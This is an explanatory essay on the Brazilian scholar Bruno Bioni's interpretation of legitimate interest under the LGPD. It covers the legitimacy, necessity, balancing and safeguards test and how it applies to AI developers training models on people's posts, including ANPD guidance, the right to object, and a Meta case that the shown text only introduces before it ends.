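# Bruno Bioni on legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI on personal data

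## Legitimate interest in Brazilian law and how Bioni reads it

Legitimate interest is a legal ground on which an organisation may use people's personal data without asking for their consent. It first appeared in a European directive of 1995, and Brazil adopted a version of it in its general data protection law, Law 13.709 of 2018 (LGPD). The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and the data subject is the person the data are about. To rely on legitimate interest, a controller must argue that it or someone else has a good reason to use the data, and that the data subject's rights do not outweigh that reason. This ground is useful to developers of artificial intelligence because a company that trains a model on the posts of millions of people can hardly get consent from each of them.

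Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian data protection scholar who founded and co-directs Data Privacy Brasil, made up of a training company and a non-profit research association in São Paulo. He is best known for his work on consent and its limits. His book *Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2021), which grew out of his master's dissertation, treats legitimate interest as an application of "contextual privacy". This is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from.

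### The three texts

His position on AI training does not come from one text. Three carry it, and they differ in how closely they bind him.

Bioni's fullest treatment of legitimate interest is *O Legítimo Interesse na LGPD* (2021), a discussion paper he signed with Mariana Rielli and Marina Kitayama, two colleagues at Data Privacy Brasil. A slightly different English version is titled *Legitimate Interests under the Brazilian General Data Protection Law* (2021). The paper came out little more than six months after the LGPD took effect, when Brazil had neither court decisions on the subject nor guidance from the data protection authority, the ANPD. Google alone funded the phase of work that produced the paper, and Google and Facebook together funded the wider project, an observatory on privacy and data protection. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, paid for the translation.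 Google and Facebook both have a direct stake in how broadly legitimate interest applies, and Facebook's owner, now called Meta, is the company in the Brazilian case discussed later. Not all the paper's conclusions suit the two companies. Companies gain if consent has no priority over legitimate interest, but most of what the paper adds makes legitimate interest more laborious to use.

The second text is a submission to a consultation that the ANPD opened in August 2023 on a preliminary study of legitimate interest. *Contribuição Data Privacy Brasil* (Mendonça, Martins and Santos, 2023) draws heavily on the 2021 report, but Bioni appears in it as a director of the organisation, not as an author. It also describes the organisation's position as still being developed. The third text, a public note from 2024, concerns Meta's use of Brazilian users' posts to train AI. The 2021 report is the safest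 of the three as evidence of Bioni's own views.

### Four articles of the LGPD

Article 7 lists ten legal bases, including consent, and a controller needs one of them for any use of ordinary personal data. Item IX, legitimate interest, allows a controller to use data when necessary for the legitimate interests "of the controller or of a third party", unless the data subject's fundamental rights and freedoms prevail.

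Article 10 sets conditions whose exact wording matters to a dispute discussed below. The opening sentence allows the controller's legitimate interest to support only legitimate purposes, considered from concrete situations that "include, but are not limited to" two items. Item I is the support and promotion of the controller's activities. Item II is the protection of the data subject's regular exercise of rights, or the provision of services that benefit the data subject, respecting that person's legitimate expectations and fundamental rights and freedoms. The word "and" joins the two items. Three numbered paragraphs add that the controller may use only the data strictly necessary for the purpose, that it must take steps to make the use transparent, and that the ANPD may ask it for a data protection impact report, subject to trade secrets.

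Article 11 lists the legal bases for processing sensitive data (health, religion, political opinion, sexual life and the like), as article 7 does for other personal data, but it omits legitimate interest. Teófilo, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Hipóteses legais de tratamento de dados pessoais*, the ANPD's official guide, conclude from the omission that the basis is unavailable for sensitive data. In their example, a clinic that wants to use patients' records to improve its administration must get specific consent or find another basis in article 11. The two kinds of data are not always easy to separate. Mendonça and colleagues cite the Cryopraxis case, in which ordinary registration data from a prenatal clinic made it possible to infer that the people registered were pregnant. A collection of social media posts raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since people write about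 their illnesses, faith and politics alongside everything else.

Article 37 requires controllers to keep records of what they do with personal data, especially when they rely on legitimate interest. Bioni and his co-authors infer from this that controllers must put the legitimate interest test in writing.

### How the basis entered the bill

The first draft, which the Ministry of Justice published in December 2010, contained none of this. It made free, express and informed consent the rule and every other ground an exception. The first public consultation lasted about five months and drew 794 contributions. According to a count by the direct marketing industry's association, only Nokia's contribution asked for anything like the present legitimate interest basis.

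Legitimate interest appeared in July 2015 in Senator Aloysio Nunes's new version of a Senate bill, which listed it alongside the other legal bases and limited it by a single proviso about the data subject's rights. The Ministry was then running a second consultation on its own draft, which drew more than 1,800 contributions. Telecommunications companies such as Claro and Vivo, the banking federation Febraban and the technology association Brasscom wanted the new basis. They presented it as a kind of tacit consent and argued that consumers were tired of requests for explicit consent.

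Accounts differ on how strongly civil society resisted legitimate interest. In an interview quoted in a report by Bioni and colleagues, Bioni remembers non-governmental organisations answering "I don't want legitimate interests", while academics took a middle position and proposed accepting the basis with restrictions. But the report also cites a study of the consultation by the research centre InternetLab, which found that no organisation had rejected the proposal outright. The written record is the better evidence, and it suggests that much of the resistance was to legitimate interest without limits.

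The limits came mainly from two research bodies, ITS Rio and GPoPAI, a group at the University of São Paulo. Both asked for an explicit test weighing the controller's interest against the data subject's. The government's 2016 bill adopted much of what they asked for. Its article 10 covered legitimate expectations, transparency, a way to object, data minimisation, anonymisation and impact reports. In 2016 GPoPAI also published a study by Bioni of the competing bills, so he was close to one side of the history he describes.

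The rapporteur in the lower house, Orlando Silva, dropped anonymisation from the protections, and the others remained in dispute to the end. Beatriz Barbosa of the media rights group Intervozes says she found him in a committee room half an hour before he filed his final text and handed him a notepad sheet with two passages that civil society wanted included. He told his drafter to add them. The lower house passed that version, and the Senate endorsed it.

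### Equal rank, heavier burden

Bioni first claims that the ten legal bases have no order of precedence, so consent is not the default and legitimate interest is not a last resort. He argues this from the layout of article 7, which lists the bases as parallel items, and from its history, since the drafters first ranked consent highest and then deliberately moved away from that. Silva and Martins say the same in *Interesse e Legitimidade*, a chapter on the ANPD's view of legitimate interest, but they cite the 2021 report for it and so add little independent support. The text of the law is clear enough on this point that the claim doesn't need much support.

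The second claim is that whoever relies on legitimate interest carries a heavier burden of argument, even though it ranks equally with the other legal bases. Article 6 of the LGPD already applies principles such as specific purpose, necessity and transparency to every use of personal data, on any legal basis. Article 10 repeats several of them for legitimate interest alone. Bioni and colleagues observe in the Portuguese version that much of Article 10 would serve no purpose if this repetition added nothing. They take it to mean that the controller must show more, and in more detail, than it would under another basis.

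There is also a practical reason for this. With consent, the data subject decides, but with legitimate interest the controller makes the first judgment about whether its own interest is good enough, so it should at least give reasons that others can check. The warning that legitimate interest must not become a "blank cheque" has therefore recurred since the congressional debates. Mendonça and colleagues repeat it in 2023, and add that the vaguer the stated interest, the harder it is to weigh anything against it. In Bioni's scheme, the controller meets the burden with a four-phase test (legitimacy, necessity, balancing and safeguards).

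Bioni and his co-authors advise a controller to check whether another legal basis fits before relying on legitimate interest. They recommend this because most other bases require less argument, which saves the controller work, and not because legitimate interest ranks below them.

### Whose interests, and which conditions

The third claim, which is the contested one, is that article 10's conditions apply when the interest belongs to a third party and that a controller must meet all of them.

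Article 7 mentions third parties, but article 10 does not, and its opening sentence and first two paragraphs refer only to the controller's interest. On a literal reading, article 10's conditions therefore do not apply when a controller acts in someone else's interest. Bioni and colleagues concede that this reading is valid, but they argue that the legislature designed article 10 to govern every use of legitimate interest, and that nothing in the law explains why third parties should have lighter duties. The cases they have in mind include banks sharing data to stop card fraud, a buyer examining a company before a merger, and researchers studying court files.

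The literal reading would also create a large loophole, which strengthens their reply. Almost any controller can describe its interest as somebody else's. An AI developer could escape the conditions by saying that it trains its model for the benefit of users or society. The ANPD has sided with Bioni. According to Mendonça and colleagues, its 2023 draft reaffirmed article 10's requirements for third parties, and the glossary that includes the ANPD's *Legítima Expectativa* entry requires a concrete situation whether the interest is the controller's or a third party's. Mendonça and her co-authors would also require a separate justification for each kind of third party, since an interest of "the collectivity" is much harder to define than that of a named company.

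Whether the conditions are cumulative is a harder question, and the literal reading has more support here. A list that follows "include, but are not limited to" is a list of examples, and a case need not match all of them. On this reading, promoting the controller's activities is a sufficient purpose by itself, and the words about legitimate expectations at the end of item II apply only to that item. The Portuguese grammar also supports this reading, because the expectations are "his" (*dele*), referring to the data subject just named in item II. The drafting history supports it slightly, since legitimate expectations had their own paragraph in the 2016 bill but appear at the end of item II in the law as passed.

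Bioni and his co-authors have two answers. One is that the items are joined by "and", not "or", so both must be met. This argument is weak, because an open list of examples can also use "and". If the word did make both items compulsory, every use of the basis would have to promote the controller's business and also protect or benefit the data subject, and several of the report's own examples would fail, including the court researchers. Bioni and his co-authors also give the argument uneven weight. In the English version, they first offer it "for the purpose of argument", then repeat it without that reservation when they discuss good faith. In the Portuguese version's section on cumulative conditions, they argue from purpose alone.

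The argument from purpose is much stronger. Article 10 exists to make controllers balance their interests against those of data subjects. If promoting the controller's own activities were enough, a company could satisfy the article by citing its business plan, and there would be nothing to balance. The literal reading also has an odd result that Bioni and his co-authors do not mention in that passage. People's expectations would count when the controller acts for their benefit, which is when they need protection least, but not when it acts only for its own.

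Other parts of the law also protect fundamental rights and expectations. Article 7 rules out legitimate interest as a basis when fundamental rights prevail, so those rights count under either item, however one reads article 10. For expectations, Bioni and colleagues rely on good faith, which article 6 places above all its other principles. In Brazilian private law, good faith includes a duty not to betray the other party's trust. A controller that uses data in a way people had no reason to foresee breaches that duty under either item.

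So the claim holds, but more narrowly than the word "cumulative" suggests. The two items are examples of purposes, and a controller needs only one of them, or another legitimate purpose like them. Whichever purpose it chooses, it must still do the balancing. The ANPD's guide fits this narrower version better than either extreme. Teófilo and colleagues present the two items as purposes that may count as legitimate, and elsewhere expect the controller to weigh its interest against data subjects' rights and legitimate expectations, without confining this to item II. The difference matters considerably for AI training, because a company that trains a model to improve its own products is promoting its own activities, which falls under item I. On the literal reading, article 10 would never require the company to ask whether the people who wrote the posts it trains on could have expected that use.

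## Testing the purpose, the need for the data and people's expectations

Bioni and colleagues divided the test into legitimacy, necessity, balancing and safeguards because four phases fit the structure of article 10. Of the European models they could choose from, the British data protection authority's had three phases, while that of the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body of EU data protection authorities, had four. Bioni's own book also has a four-step test, so this part of the scheme is clearly his. The ANPD later settled on three phases.

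The 2021 report applies the test to 26 invented cases from ten fields, such as employment, advertising and AI. Bioni and his co-authors wanted to show which phase needs the most care in each field, not to rule on each case. The cases are therefore evidence of how they reason, not of what a Brazilian court or regulator would decide.

### A lawful purpose in a concrete situation

In the legitimacy phase, the controller states what it wants the data for. It must show that no law forbids this purpose and that the purpose arises from a concrete situation. A purpose is narrower than an interest. Keeping the people in a building safe is an interest, and installing access controls at the entrance is a purpose that serves it.

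The lawfulness requirement is usually easy to meet. Bioni gives the example of an employer that fails it by collecting data about its workers' pregnancies or HIV status, which Brazilian law prohibits even if the workers consent. Bioni and colleagues consider companies' use of AI lawful in principle.

Concreteness is harder to show. A controller cannot rely on a situation that may never arise, or on one so abstract that it could describe anything. Renato Leite Monteiro, a data protection specialist, told a congressional hearing in 2017 that nobody should process data on the assumption that a hypothetical future purpose might be useful to society. Mendonça and colleagues add that the situation must exist now.

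Mendonça and her co-authors wanted the ANPD to give examples of purposes that are too vague, and they suggest "service improvement", which companies often give as their reason for using data. It could mean fixing a faulty interface, making pages easier to read or a great many other things. They contrast it with the purpose of a company that studies navigation patterns to improve its web page. From that purpose, one can tell that the company needs data on the time visitors spend on the site, their clicks on each button and the route they take to reach a given page, and that something like a behavioural profile of every visitor would be too much.

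The ANPD had already applied similar reasoning in 2021, when it examined WhatsApp's new privacy policy and found "service improvement" and "personalisation" too generic to support legitimate interest. Silva and Martins recount this in *Para além da proteção de dados*, a collection edited by Bentes, Bioni and colleagues (2023). The 2021 report is more lenient in practice. Nearly all of its hypothetical controllers pass the first phase, including an advertising agency whose stated interest is to promote its ad-targeting business.

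None of these texts applies the requirement to AI training, so what follows is an inference from them. "Training our models" is much closer to "service improvement" than to the study of navigation patterns, because it names an activity without saying what the activity is for. A bank that trains a model on past card payments to detect fraud has a concrete purpose, against which it can judge which details of each payment the model needs. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't so easily say which data its model needs, because it wants the model to write letters, summarise contracts and do things its customers have not thought of yet.

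Mendonça and colleagues treat a direct advantage to the controller as a sign of a concrete situation. A developer could therefore argue that its plans are not speculative, since the project exists and the company will profit from it directly. That would show that the situation is real and present, but it would not make the purpose any less vague.

The regulator held a consultation on AI between November 2024 and January 2025, with 124 participants. One suggestion for narrowing the purpose was that developers of general-purpose systems should identify the riskiest capabilities and state which uses they exclude (ANPD, 2025). That would not make a general purpose specific, but it would provide useful information for the later phases. Another contributor argued, much as Monteiro had, that the mere possibility of training a model one day does not justify storing personal data now. The ANPD's summary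 of the replies does not name the contributors who expressed these views, which are not the regulator's own.

### The least data and the least harm

In the necessity phase, the controller must use only as much personal data as its purpose needs, and it must reduce the harm that the processing could do, for example by anonymising the data or replacing names with codes. Bioni and colleagues separate these duties because almost any use of personal data can harm someone, however little data the controller holds. A company that has cut its data to the minimum must therefore still reduce the possible harm, and most of that work falls under safeguards.

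They place "necessary" between "useful" and "indispensable". A controller does not have to prove that its purpose would be impossible without the data, but it can't rely on convenience. It has to ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. If there is none, or if the alternative would take disproportionate effort, the data are necessary.

One of their cases concerns a hotel chain that investigates thefts from guest rooms. Its staff open doors with electronic cards, which record who entered and when. Its corridor cameras also film the bedroom doors and sometimes the inside of a room when its door is open. The card records serve the same purpose with much less intrusion, and the review in the example recommends that the hotel point its cameras only at corridors and lifts.

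WhatsApp had trouble with this phase too. It had listed the kinds of data it used and its purposes, but not which data each purpose strictly required. Silva and Martins report that the ANPD insisted a controller should ask whether the data are necessary for the purpose, not whether the activity is necessary for the controller's own interest. This distinction matters a good deal for AI, because a company may well need to train models to stay in business, but that doesn't show that it needs particular people's posts to do so.

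#### When more data always helps

The hardest case for this phase is the advertising agency. Two siblings take over the family firm, which has always worked in television, and want to move into online advertising. They plan to place cookies on websites, collect browsing data, build behavioural profiles and use them to target advertisements. The sister, who handles the legal side, notes that they may collect only the minimum data. But she can't say what the minimum is, because more and better data always make the targeting more precise.

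Bioni and colleagues do not really solve this problem. They observe that an advertiser can do without names because it usually needs to know only which group a person belongs to. Removing names helps with the second duty by lowering the risk to each person, but it does little for the first, because the agency can still collect unlimited browsing data.

AI training has the same problem, at least when its purpose is general. If the purpose is to build the best possible model, and more varied text generally makes a better model, then every post is "necessary" and the necessity phase excludes nothing. Some contributors to the ANPD's consultation came close to accepting this. According to the ANPD, one argued that minimisation can't mean using less data than a high-quality generative system needs. But quality has no natural limit, so the amount of data needed has none either. Others took the opposite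 view, that large-scale processing for training is incompatible with the principle of necessity.

Neither position fits well with Bioni's reading of "necessary". The strict one rules out large volumes in advance, regardless of whether a less intrusive method exists. The lenient one treats whatever improves the model as necessary, which is very close to "useful". A third group of contributors comes closer to his reading. They would require an organisation to show that the volume is technically justified for the particular project, and to document why. A developer could do this by setting a performance level in advance and testing whether it can be reached with less personal data, or with anonymised or synthetic data (computer-generated text). If it can, without disproportionate effort, the personal posts were useful but not necessary. This procedure extends Bioni's test to training and does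 not appear in his texts.

The duty of least harm is easier to meet in training a language model than in targeted advertising. An advertising agency wants to reach particular people again, so it has to keep some link to them. The developer of a language model usually has no interest in who wrote a given post, so it can remove names and contact details without defeating its purpose. Even then, a post can still identify its writer, or somebody else, by what it describes.

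### Good faith and what people could expect

In the balancing phase, the controller weighs its interest against the data subject's legitimate expectations and fundamental rights and freedoms. These expectations count whatever the controller's purpose. Bioni and colleagues derive them from good faith, which has two parts here.

The first part is loyalty, the duty not to betray people's trust. It allows secondary uses of data, meaning uses for a purpose other than the one for which the controller collected them, as long as these do not contradict the original context. The second part is care, which Mendonça and colleagues link to the rule against abuse of rights in Brazil's Civil Code. Under that rule, people act unlawfully if, in exercising a right, they clearly exceed the limits set by its economic or social purpose. In their examples, a company fails in loyalty if it sends targeted e-mail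 to people who have never dealt with it, and in care if it collects far more data than it needs to fight fraud, because a security breach would then do more damage.

In the Portuguese version of their 2021 report, Bioni and colleagues give fraud prevention as an area where the controller's interest may prevail over people's expectations. Those expectations do not depend entirely on what a particular user thought. Under the model test at the end of the report, they can be inferred from an existing relationship or, if there is none, from whether an average person could have foreseen the use.

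The ANPD's 2023 draft offered four criteria for working out what people could expect:

- whether the controller already had a relationship with the data subject;
- where the data came from and how the controller got them (directly, from a third party or from public sources);
- the context and period of collection;
- the original purpose, and how compatible the new use is with it.

Mendonça and colleagues proposed two more: how intrusive the use is and whether people have accessible ways to exercise their rights, especially the right to object. In their example, a customer who buys a novel from an online bookshop probably expects recommendations based on past purchases. The customer does not expect the shop to combine those purchases with phone location, social media posts and purchases from partner sites to predict when the customer will buy impulsively or accept a higher price. The shop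 also hides the way to unsubscribe.

Intrusiveness is a sensible addition, since the four original criteria barely cover how far a use goes. The other addition, a clear opt-out, is less convincing as a measure of expectation. It gives people some control over a use but does not show that they expected it when they handed over the data, and a company could cite its own opt-out as proof that nobody was surprised. Mendonça and her co-authors argue, however, that objecting lets people help to define what is reasonable, which is a good reason to count the opt-out in the balance as a whole.

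#### Two secondary uses

Two of the 2021 cases show the limits of legitimate interest. In the first, an association runs an online platform for job seekers. It collects their contact details, education and work experience, checks them against vacancies and tells suitable candidates where to apply. Because this is slow, it decides to send candidates' details straight to the companies that are hiring. Bioni and colleagues treat the sharing as a new use that needs its own legal basis, and apply the whole test to it.

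The platform passes these tests. Candidates gave their details to find work, so putting them in touch with employers is close to what they had in mind. The platform shares data only when a candidate matches a vacancy, and it shares only what the employer needs to judge the match and make contact. It doesn't normally handle sensitive data, and it makes no predictions about people. Candidates stand to gain from the sharing, and those who dislike it can opt out and approach companies another way.

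In the second case, a large technology company merges the data from its search engine, e-mail service, web browser and maps. It collected each set for a different purpose (customising services, developing new products, showing personalised advertisements and analytics) and now wants to use all the data for all four. This fails the legitimate interest test. Merging the data contradicts the limits the company set when it collected them, and makes it hard to justify why any one purpose needs so much. The company also gave users no new information and no effective way to object. These faults concern necessity and safeguards, but Bioni and his co-authors also count them in the balancing, which goes against the company as a result.

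A controller's earlier failures therefore also count against it in the balancing phase. A developer that has described its purpose vaguely and can't say how much data is enough has a weaker case even before users' expectations are considered. Of the 26 cases, the one about merged databases is also the closest to training a general-purpose model, since in both a company takes data from one setting and uses them for almost everything. But merging databases gives the company a fuller picture of each user, which training is not normally meant to do. So the comparison supports objections to the purpose and necessity of training more than objections to its intrusiveness.

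### The 2021 chapter on artificial intelligence

The report's short chapter on AI presents two cases. In the first, a pandemic closes Brazil's schools for a year, and the government replaces the national university entrance exam with a score that an AI system calculates from pupils' school marks. The government relies on legitimate interest, uses only academic records and promises transparency, but protests follow. Critics say that nobody can understand how the system weighs its criteria, and that when pupils took their school tests, they did not expect the results to decide university admission.

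The second case is about a computer company that automates staff bonuses using data on productivity and profit. Its board worries that the system will misjudge merit or make discriminatory inferences. The company limits the data to the last five years, explains how the bonuses are calculated and gives employees a safe place to challenge the results. Managers see no conflict with employees' expectations, because the company had already used the same information to award bonuses.

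Bioni and colleagues conclude from these cases that the use of AI can become critical at the balancing stage, because an AI system may produce decisions that greatly affect people without making it clear how it reached them. They raise discrimination in the bonus case but not in this general explanation.

The chapter mostly concerns AI in use, and it appeared before the disputes over generative AI. It mentions training only briefly, in the paragraph on necessity. There the authors acknowledge that AI systems often need a substantial amount of data to "learn", but write that the controller must still make very clear why the data are necessary for the specific purpose. Their main worry is hard to apply to people whose posts are used as training data, because training a language model does not in itself decide anything about them.

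The complaint about expectations applies much better to AI training. The government later found a new purpose for the pupils' marks, and somebody who wrote a post ten years ago is in a similar position. The period of collection is one of the ANPD's criteria, and it is a serious difficulty for old posts because few people writing then could have foreseen that a company would use their words to build a text generator. A platform at least has a relationship with its users, but a developer that copies posts from the open web usually has none with the people who wrote them. Neither has one with the people mentioned in the posts. In the Meta case, the ANPD had to decide what a platform's users could expect.

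Mendonça and colleagues would exclude children's and adolescents' data from the balancing altogether. They argue that Article 14 of the LGPD, which requires any use of this data to be in the child's or adolescent's best interest, leaves no room to weigh a company's interest against theirs. The ANPD had already decided in 2023 that all the legal bases remain available for children's data. Its draft gives the example of a shopping centre whose security cameras can also help to find lost children. But the ANPD expected legitimate interest to be a residual option for this group, better suited to cases where the controller knows the child directly and the use protects or benefits the child. It is hard to see training a general-purpose model on a fifteen-year-old's posts as such a case, so a developer with such posts in its data would struggle to rely on legitimate interest under either view.

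## Informing people, letting them object and recording the test

In the first three phases, the controller assesses its own processing. Bioni and colleagues make safeguards a fourth phase so that data subjects, and organisations that represent them, can respond to that assessment. They compare this phase to the guarantee in Brazilian court procedure that each party can contest the other's case. They base it on one of the LGPD's stated foundations, informational self-determination, which means people's control over what others do with information about them.

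The comparison with a court overstates data subjects' role, because a court hears both sides before it decides, whereas data subjects may learn of the controller's decision only after the processing has started. Bioni and colleagues accept this and describe a "deferred" self-determination, which people can exercise during the processing as well as before it. The phase also includes pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), which protects people without giving them any say.

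In the English version, Bioni and colleagues describe the phase more modestly, as a way to "tip the balance" in favour of the processing and as an opportunity for outside scrutiny. These aims can conflict, because a controller that wants to tip the balance will look for measures that make its project acceptable, and those may not include inviting criticism.

### Telling people about the use

In the Portuguese version, Bioni and colleagues expect the controller to tell data subjects that it is processing their data, on which legal basis, and why its interest outweighs theirs. It should give this information separately and in language that is easy to understand. The English version doesn't include the explanation of why the controller's interest outweighs theirs. This omission matters because people can't challenge the controller's reasoning without seeing it.

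Informing people does not by itself make a use legitimate. Teófilo and colleagues give the example of an employer that measures productivity and catches leaks of confidential information with software that uses employees' webcams and records everything they type. The employer can't rely on legitimate interest even if its privacy policy announces the monitoring, because it collects far more than it needs and the employees have no effective way to object. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't create an expectation of training just by adding a line about it to its privacy policy.

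Bioni and colleagues allow an exception to individual notice when it would take more than a "reasonable effort". The legal support for this is thin, because they borrow the phrase from European law and the provision they cite as an example is about checking that a parent has consented on a child's behalf. They still expect a controller that can't inform each person to publish information without waiting to be asked, so that regulators and interest groups can check the processing. Abusive processing can also harm whole groups, for instance through discrimination by race or gender, which one person looking at their own data may not notice. Publication can also save the controller work by answering questions that people would otherwise send individually.

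The exception fits scraping (the automated copying of web pages) well, although Bioni and his co-authors do not discuss that case. A developer that copies a stranger's post may have a username but no address, so it would have to collect more personal data to identify and notify the writer. A platform that trains on its own users' posts has no such excuse, because it can message them. Meta did not tell its Brazilian users about the training, according to an ANPD director's vote summarised on the legal news site Migalhas.

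People without an account have no reason to read the developer's privacy policy, so they need a fuller public notice. It could name the sites the developer copied, give the dates and explain how to object. Most of the people who wrote the copied text would still never see the notice, but journalists and consumer groups could use it on their behalf. These details are an inference from Bioni's reasoning.

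### Publishing the test itself

Bioni and colleagues also cautiously suggest that controllers should publish the legitimate interest test, as one possible consequence of transparency. Mendonça and colleagues took up the suggestion and asked the ANPD to recommend that every controller have a public version of its test or explain in its privacy policy how it weighed the interests. They also wanted the public to have access to the test whenever the ANPD investigates or sanctions a company.

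Their reason is that, under the LGPD, procedure often matters more than the result, especially whether the controller weighed the interests properly and chose suitable safeguards. Outsiders can't judge that from the controller's conclusion alone.

This is a good argument for publication as a matter of policy, but a weaker argument that the law already requires it. Article 37 requires controllers to keep records but not to publish them, and a controller can be open about its processing without releasing the whole assessment.

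Trade secrets also limit what a company must publish. Article 10 protects them even when the ANPD asks for an impact report, so a company can hardly have to reveal them in a document its competitors can read. The "public version" that Mendonça and colleagues propose leaves room for omissions, although they do not specify which. An AI developer could plausibly withhold the exact mix of its training data or its filtering methods. It would be harder to justify withholding the purpose, the kinds of personal data or the reasons for thinking that people could expect the use, since data subjects need this information to object.

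### An objection that depends on a breach

The Article 29 Working Party, the former European advisory body, gave an unconditional opt-out as an example of a safeguard. By contrast, Article 18, paragraph 2 of the LGPD lets people object to processing that does not rest on consent, but only if the controller has failed to comply with the law. Read literally, this gives them very little, because a controller has to stop unlawful processing whether or not anyone objects.

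Bioni proposed a broader reading in his book, and the 2021 report adopts it. The argument has four steps:

1. The controller must tell people about the processing and its purpose.
2. Once they know, they can express a view on it.
3. A person may disagree because the use goes against their legitimate expectations.
4. If the controller does not respect that disagreement, it breaches the law, which satisfies the condition in article 18.

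Bioni and colleagues add that people's expectations would mean little if they could not act on them. They also argue that the legal bases rank equally, so if people can withdraw consent at any time, it would be inconsistent if they could hardly ever escape processing based on legitimate interest.

As these steps stand, the argument is circular. People may object only if the controller has breached the law, but the breach in step 4 is the controller's refusal to respect the objection. That refusal is unlawful only if the person already had a right to object.

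Bioni and colleagues avoid this circular reasoning when they summarise their findings, because they base the right to object on the frustrated trust rather than on the refusal. A use that people had no reason to expect may breach article 10 and the duty of good faith before anybody objects. Teófilo and colleagues reason the same way in the ANPD's guide, where they write that people may object if they believe a use violates their legitimate expectations and therefore the LGPD.

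This version is sound, but it gives people less. If the test is what an average person could foresee, one user's dislike does not make a foreseeable use unlawful. If nobody could have foreseen the use, the controller may have to stop it for everyone, including those who never complained. An objection mainly leads to a second review, where the person can raise facts that the controller could not know when it weighed the interests of millions of people at once, such as a post that reveals where a stalking victim lives. In the English version, Bioni and colleagues come close to this view. They treat an objection as a strong indication that the processing may conflict with the person's expectations or rights, but the controller can still rebut it.

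The comparison with consent adds little to the argument. Equal rank means that either basis can make processing lawful, but that does not mean people can opt out on the same terms under both.

#### When the controller may refuse

Bioni and colleagues say the right to object generally applies but isn't absolute. In their example, an employee can't stop an employer from keeping a record of the employee's misconduct simply by claiming not to have expected it, because the employer's interest may prevail. They also mention fraud prevention.

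These limits do not apply easily to AI training. The employer needs the record of that particular employee, and fraud prevention would fail if fraudsters could opt out, but omitting one person's posts has almost no effect on a language model. A developer would therefore find it hard to justify refusing an individual objection, even if its general case for training were strong.

In their chapter in the collection by Bentes and colleagues, Silva and Martins write that when a person objects, the controller must stop processing their data immediately. For Bioni and his co-authors, an objection starts an assessment of all the interests involved and does not automatically end the processing.

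A controller can avoid this dispute by offering everyone an opt-out, whether or not it has broken the law. Bioni and colleagues recommend this as good practice. Mendonça and colleagues go further and argue that legitimate interest is valid only if people have effective ways to exercise their rights. The controller must provide a contact channel and show that it works and that people can easily use it.

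They support this with a 2022 decision by the Belgian data protection authority against IAB Europe, an online advertising association. Its system used a cookie to record users' preferences for real-time bidding, the automated auctions in which advertisers compete to show someone an ad. In Mendonça and colleagues' account, the authority accepted the advertising purpose as a legitimate interest and found that the association collected only the data it strictly needed and did not keep them indefinitely. But the association failed the balancing test because it neither told users about the cookie nor gave them a way to object.

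The decision shows that a controller can pass the earlier phases and still fail because it offers no opt-out. It is weaker evidence about Brazil, because the European right to object, unlike the Brazilian one, does not depend on a breach of the law.

### Objecting to a finished model

Under the ANPD's guide, people who object can ask the controller to stop processing and delete their data, and can petition the ANPD if the controller refuses. These remedies suit a customer database, but neither Teófilo and colleagues nor Bioni and his co-authors explain how they would apply to a trained model, so what follows is an inference.

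An objection made before training can keep a person's posts out of the model. After training, the developer can delete the posts from its stored dataset, which keeps them out of the next model but does not undo their effect on the existing one. It could also retrain the model without them, which would be very expensive for a single objection, or block answers that reveal information about the person. Whether the LGPD requires either step depends partly on whether the model itself still contains personal data, which the guide leaves open. The ANPD put artificial intelligence on its regulatory agenda for 2025–2026, so it may address the question.

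Timing therefore matters more for training than for most uses of data. Deferred self-determination works only if people can still affect the processing when they hear about it. If a developer announces the training after it has finished, people have lost their most effective remedy. Bioni's argument for a fourth phase implies that the developer should announce its plans early enough for people to respond.

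Safeguards can also conflict. Once a developer has removed names from its data, it may be unable to find the posts of someone who objects. It could deal with objections before it removes the names, or ask people for links to their posts.

### A mandatory test and an occasional impact report

Bioni and colleagues hold that the test must be done in writing before the processing starts. The English version does not prescribe its form, so a small organisation could keep a simpler record than a large one.

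A data protection impact report is a separate document that describes the risks of the processing and the measures to reduce them. Although the ANPD can request one under article 10, Bioni and colleagues do not infer that every controller relying on legitimate interest must prepare one. The need for a report depends on whether the processing is high-risk, whatever its legal basis. They also worry that routine reports would become trivial. The test may uncover a high risk and so lead to a report.

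In the ANPD's guide, Teófilo and colleagues first write that a test must precede the processing, but two pages later they call it good practice and a recommended measure. In Legalmondo's *Brazil* (2025), a summary for foreign companies, a lawyer concludes that the law does not require them to document the test but warns that a record will be critical in an investigation.

Bioni's reading has more support in the law. A controller can't know whether it may use legitimate interest without weighing the interests, and article 37 singles out this basis in its record-keeping requirement. But the requirement is for records of processing operations, which leaves some room to argue that a full written assessment is optional.

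The disagreement matters less for large AI developers. Teófilo and colleagues expect a more detailed test when new technologies use massive amounts of personal data. They also list the use of children's data among the criteria for high risk, so a developer with teenagers' posts in its dataset may also need an impact report, which can include the test. The ANPD has drafted a guide to high-risk processing that may make the criteria more precise. The federal government's legal office, AGU (2025), reviewed the draft.

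### What the ANPD took from the 2023 submission

The ANPD's three phases are purpose, necessity, and balancing together with safeguards. Its optional template still includes questions about transparency, objection and deletion, so a controller that follows it covers most of Bioni's fourth phase. But the template presents these as measures for the controller to weigh, and drops the idea that the last phase belongs to the data subjects.

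Data Privacy Brasil had more success with some of its other requests, and parts of the guide repeat its submission almost word for word.

| Request by Mendonça and colleagues | Response in the ANPD's 2024 guide |
|---|---|
| Distinguish between kinds of third party | Repeats the request almost word for word, but gives no separate criteria |
| Explain how good faith links expectations to legitimate interest | Adds an explanation in very similar terms |
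| Consider intrusiveness and ways to exercise rights when assessing expectations | Mentions both, but keeps the original list of four criteria |
| Identify "service improvement" as too vague a purpose | Does not do so |
| Make effective ways to exercise rights a condition of using the basis | Calls accessible channels important, but sets no such condition |
| Recommend a public version of the test, and public access to it during enforcement | Recommends neither |
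| Set firm conditions for using children's data | Keeps them as tendencies, asks for extra caution where they are missing, and drops the draft's remark that this use tends to be residual |

The ANPD mostly accepted explanations of principle and left out the requests that would have given outsiders more power. Teófilo and colleagues discuss scrutiny by data subjects and civil society but do not ask controllers to show the test to either group. This is a particular problem for people whose posts a developer has scraped, because they are the least likely to be notified individually and depend most on others to examine the company's reasoning.

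## Judging a real case: Meta and the posts of Brazilian users

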